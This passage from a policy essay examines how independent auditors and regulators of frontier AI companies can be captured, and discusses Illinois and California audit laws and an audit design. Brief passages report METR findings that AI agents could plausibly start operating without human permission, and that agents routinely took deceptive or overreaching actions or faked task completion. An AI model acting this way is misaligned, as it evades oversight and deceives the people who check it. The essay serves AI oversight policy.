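Governments also test models, through bodies such as the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These bodies are publicly funded, but they too have relied on companies to give them access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, at the end of 2025, participation was voluntary and most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, though a few, mainly government institutes, had more.

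The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models or appoint independent experts to do so. The US state of Illinois will require yearly audits of large AI companies from 2028.

| Overseer | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can end the work | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety staff | The company | The company | The company | The company, apart from disclosures that whistleblower laws protect |
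| METR | Donors and public bodies | The companies | METR or the company | METR, but companies can remove their own confidential information |
| Apollo Research | Usually the client | The client | Apollo or the client | Apollo, within the terms of its contracts |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Mostly the companies | The government or the company | The institute, within its agreements with companies |
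| Auditors under the Illinois law | The company | The company, which the law obliges to do so | The company, by hiring another auditor the next year | The company, within legal limits |
| The Illinois regulator | Large AI companies, through a levy | State law | State lawmakers | The regulator, apart from secrets that the law protects |

There seem to be no published figures on where these overseers work after they leave. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, writes that it has to compete with leading AI companies for staff. Some evaluators are therefore probably assessing a future employer, and the prospect of a job there can influence them even if the company makes no offer.

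### Access that a company can withdraw

METR has described how its dependence on access affected its work. In early 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored these models. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small operation of this kind but could not make it hard to shut down.

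According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But a company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its confidential information. Companies could also have such information removed, and METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

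METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It challenged relatively few removals, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with the main question. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but METR might have tried harder to confirm them if it had not needed the companies' help again. A company can influence an evaluator in this way without making threats, because the evaluator already knows it could lose access.

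Letting companies withdraw quietly can also make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose six companies join an assessment and two drop out after seeing poor results. The public reads about four companies and has no reason to suspect that two others took part. Publishing the list of participants at the start would solve this, although some companies might then refuse to join.

Evaluators have good reason to work closely with companies despite these risks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents, and found weaknesses that would have been very hard to discover from outside. An evaluator who avoided all contact with companies would be more independent but would have little to report.

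A legal right of access would let evaluators cooperate with companies without having to please them. It would not guarantee the same quality of help, since a company can hand over thousands of documents and explain none of them. METR's pilot relied on company employees putting a lot of effort into working out the process. Still, a company would have less power over its auditor if it could not legally refuse or cancel the audit.

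### Political pressure and misleading models

Government overseers can face pressure from politicians as well as companies. In June 2026, as Caputo explains, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended Congress's power to protect expert agencies from removals by the president. The government has also moved some career officials into posts where it can dismiss them at will. If Congress created a federal AI regulator, a company that failed to persuade the regulator's head could ask the president to replace that person. The ruling also makes it easier to remove a regulator who has become too close to the industry, so its effect depends on who can influence the president.

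In Illinois, the attorney general brings the cases for penalties, and voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor. A company therefore can't rely on the governor alone to escape punishment.

The AI system can also mislead the people who check it. METR found that AI agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to have completed them.

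### Capture in AI policy

AI companies can capture a regulator without paying or threatening anyone. An official who needs a company's engineers to explain its model may come to see the risks as they do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulators of the AI industry are especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

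Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry exerts influence. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, ten influencing academics and nine controlling information. The interviews show the experts' concerns, but not how often companies succeed in influencing policy.

One example of the academic route is an article that called for AI policy based on science and evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that the article did not disclose five of its seventeen authors' ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded technology companies. Their arguments may still be right, but a lawmaker would want to know about these ties.

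Organisations that hope to audit AI companies have interests of their own. In 2025 California considered a bill, SB 813, to shield AI developers from some injury and damage claims if a private body had certified their models. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of those bodies, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The attorney general would have checked each applicant's independence from the industry. But a certificate that blocks lawsuits is worth more to a company than one that only reassures customers, so the company has more reason to corrupt the certifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect companies more than people. The law California passed in 2026 sets up a voluntary framework for verification organisations, according to the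 Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

People who worry about capture disagree about the remedy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the risk of capture as a reason to avoid a central government regulator. Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do most of the oversight, while governments accredit them and punish negligence. They argue that governments struggle to keep enough experts, and that splitting the work stops any one institution from controlling oversight. Some contributors work for evaluators such as Apollo Research, which would gain from a larger market for audits.

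Private auditors can be captured as well. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. There are so few leading AI developers that an auditor specialising in them could hardly avoid depending on a few clients.

### What the new laws require of auditors

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of the most advanced AI developers. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It applies to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million.

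The Illinois General Assembly's final text bans a company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bans fees that depend on the audit's results. The auditor must receive all the material it reasonably needs and must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform there. An auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed.

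The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's safety requirements, which include following its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. A company with an undemanding plan could therefore pass easily. The audit is yearly, so a company can release a model months before anyone outside examines how it decided to do so.

The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies what it removed. The law gives the regulator and the attorney general access to the report on request, but "with redactions", so they may be unable to tell whether a missing page contains a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. (Another clause keeps any unredacted audit reports they hold out of reach of freedom of information requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected them to see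 some.)

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. If breaking the rules let it release a profitable model even a week earlier, the fine alone might not deter it, though bad publicity could.

California does not require audits of how AI companies comply with state law, but from 2029 anyone who sells one will have to join a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not assess their own work, and an audit firm may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had a major role at the company in the subject of the audit.

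The rule for people moving in the other direction, from auditor to company, is much weaker. An earlier draft would have banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bans individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit, so they could start negotiating as soon as they finish. A longer ban might put good people off auditing when there are few of them, but Brundage and colleagues still recommend a waiting period in both directions.

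Two further plans appeared in December 2026. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A proposed California law would go further and place outside auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Auditors on site would notice more than auditors who visit once a year, but they could become friends with the people they check, as inspectors and brokers did in Madagascar's main port.

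### Employees who report a danger

Illinois also bans AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to a manager with power over them. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, they must also tell their directors and senior managers, except any whom a report accuses, about the reports.

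Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), these protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Anonymity also gives weak protection in a small safety team, where only a few people may know about a failed test.

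New York's law on advanced AI has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it.

Employees of outside auditors need protection too. California's register law protects an auditor's employee who reports that the audit firm has broken the auditing rules. It has no explicit protection for an employee who learns of a danger at the AI company and goes to the authorities after the audit firm decides not to report it. General employment law may help, but lawmakers could remove the doubt by explicitly covering auditors' staff who make such reports.

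### Which protections would work for AI

The field experiments on protecting overseers took place in factories, villages and town halls. AI differs from these settings because there are so few companies to audit and so few people who can audit them.

Illinois already charges large AI developers a share of the regulator's costs. Lawmakers could use the same levy to pay auditors, so that no company pays its own auditor. The levy would have to be compulsory, because with only six equal contributors, one company that stopped paying would remove a sixth of the budget. The companies could also lobby together for a lower levy, though a long-term budget would make this harder.

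Assigning evaluation teams by lottery would stop a company from always hiring the most lenient one. But there are so few teams that a company could get to know all of them and hint at jobs before the draw. A lottery can also send cybersecurity experts to assess a biological risk. Including only teams with the right skills would avoid this but leave even fewer teams to draw from.

According to the California Legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce and other opponents of the state's proposed register called it premature in 2025 because standards and qualified auditors did not yet exist. They had a point about the shortage, since assigning auditors by lottery offers little protection when there are only two teams to draw from. But people are unlikely to train as auditors until somebody will pay for audits. Governments could start with a small pool and add teams as they qualify.

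In a back-check, a second team repeats the first team's tests. It needs the same version of the model, and companies change their models often, so the company should save an exact copy when the audit starts. Even then, the results will vary a little. If the first team found 10 failures in 200 tests and the second found 18, the gap could easily be due to chance. If the second found 30, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and somebody should find out what the first team did differently.

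Two honest teams can also agree on a poor measurement. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* that AI evaluations that measure what assessors want are notoriously difficult to build. Pollution inspectors in Gujarat did not face this problem, because a chimney gas reading has a clear meaning. On questions of judgement, such as whether managers listen to safety staff, a second team can repeat the interviews but has no correct answer to check the findings against.

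A new audit team has to learn how a company trains and monitors its models, which can take months. If the team changes every year, the company's employees will always know much more than the auditors, but if it never changes, the auditors may come to depend on the company. One compromise, which nobody has tested with AI audits, is to appoint members for three years and replace a third of them each year.

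Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check evaluators' work. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces leaks, but it also keeps colleagues from noticing when a report is too lenient. The Illinois law adds to the problem by letting companies restrict note-taking and keep documents on their premises. Anyone rechecking the work would need the same clearance as the first team and access to its notes, which the company could store in a sealed archive that it cannot edit.

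None of these protections helps an honest auditor if the company deceives them. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence in an audit and consider the top two beyond current methods. At the highest level, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. For now, then, even a well-protected auditor has to trust some of what the company says.

### A pre-release audit from appointment to publication

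Suppose a company wants to release a new model in twelve weeks. An audit that uses the more promising protections could work as follows.

| Step | What happens | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, week 1 | The company reports the planned release, and the regulator announces that an audit has started | Analogy with Madagascar, where a complete list of cases exposed those that staff had kept out of the lottery |
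| Appointment, week 1 | The regulator publicly draws a lead team and a checking team, leaving out teams with financial ties to the company | Evidence from Gujarat, but as part of a package and with many more auditors |
| Payment, week 1 | A levy on all large developers pays both teams a fixed fee that covers the full cost | Evidence from Gujarat, with the same limits |
| Access, weeks 1–2 | The company saves a copy of the model, opens its records and explains any refusal in writing | METR's pilot shows that close access is possible; a legal duty to give it is untested |
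| Test plan, week 2 | The lead team files its tests and pass marks with the regulator before it sees any results | Analogy with exams, where early weights prevent officials from favouring a known candidate |
| Testing, weeks 3–7 | The lead team tests the model and interviews staff | Current practice, though methods are still developing |
| Back-check, week 8 | The checking team repeats a random fifth of the tests without seeing the first results | Evidence from Gujarat, for results that a second team can reproduce |
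| Corrections, week 9 | The company points out factual errors, and the regulator keeps a record of every change | METR gave companies a similar week; its effect on honesty is unmeasured |
| Full report, week 10 | The lead team sends the report to the company and the regulator on the same day | Reasoning, not evidence: the company cannot hide a finding that the regulator already has |
| Publication, week 12 | The regulator publishes the report and decides which of the company's proposed redactions to accept | Evidence from Brazil that published audits deter others, but from town halls |

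Suppose a regulator has six accredited teams and excludes one because it owns shares in the company. The regulator then draws a lead team and a checking team at random from the other five. If two of the five are secretly willing to help the company, the chance that both are drawn is 2/5 × 1/4, or 10%. If the company chose the teams itself, it could make sure to get those two. The 10% figure assumes that the draw is fair, so somebody outside the regulator should confirm that all five names went in.

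The hardest choice is whether auditors should be able to block a model's release. Like the auditors who had to approve office purchases in Punjab, an AI auditor with a veto could cause costly delays, or demand money or a job for signing on time. But releasing a model that helps someone make a biological weapon does more harm than overpaying for paper, and a company cannot recall a model once others have copied it.

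A reasonable compromise is for the auditors to report and the regulator to decide. The regulator could order a pause of a few weeks if it gave written reasons and a court could review them quickly. If the company caused a delay by withholding material, the deadline would be extended. If the auditors were slow, the company could go ahead, and the regulator would disclose publicly that the audit was incomplete. Companies would then have a reason to bribe the regulator, but the regulator would have to explain in public why it ignored a critical report.

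The audit would also give companies a new reason to avoid calling something a release. A company could use a powerful model internally for months, or describe a major change as a small update. METR assessed companies' internal models partly because risks can arise before the public gets access, and it plans to repeat such assessments periodically rather than wait for new products. A regulator could also pick some audit dates at random and include models the company doesn't plan to sell.
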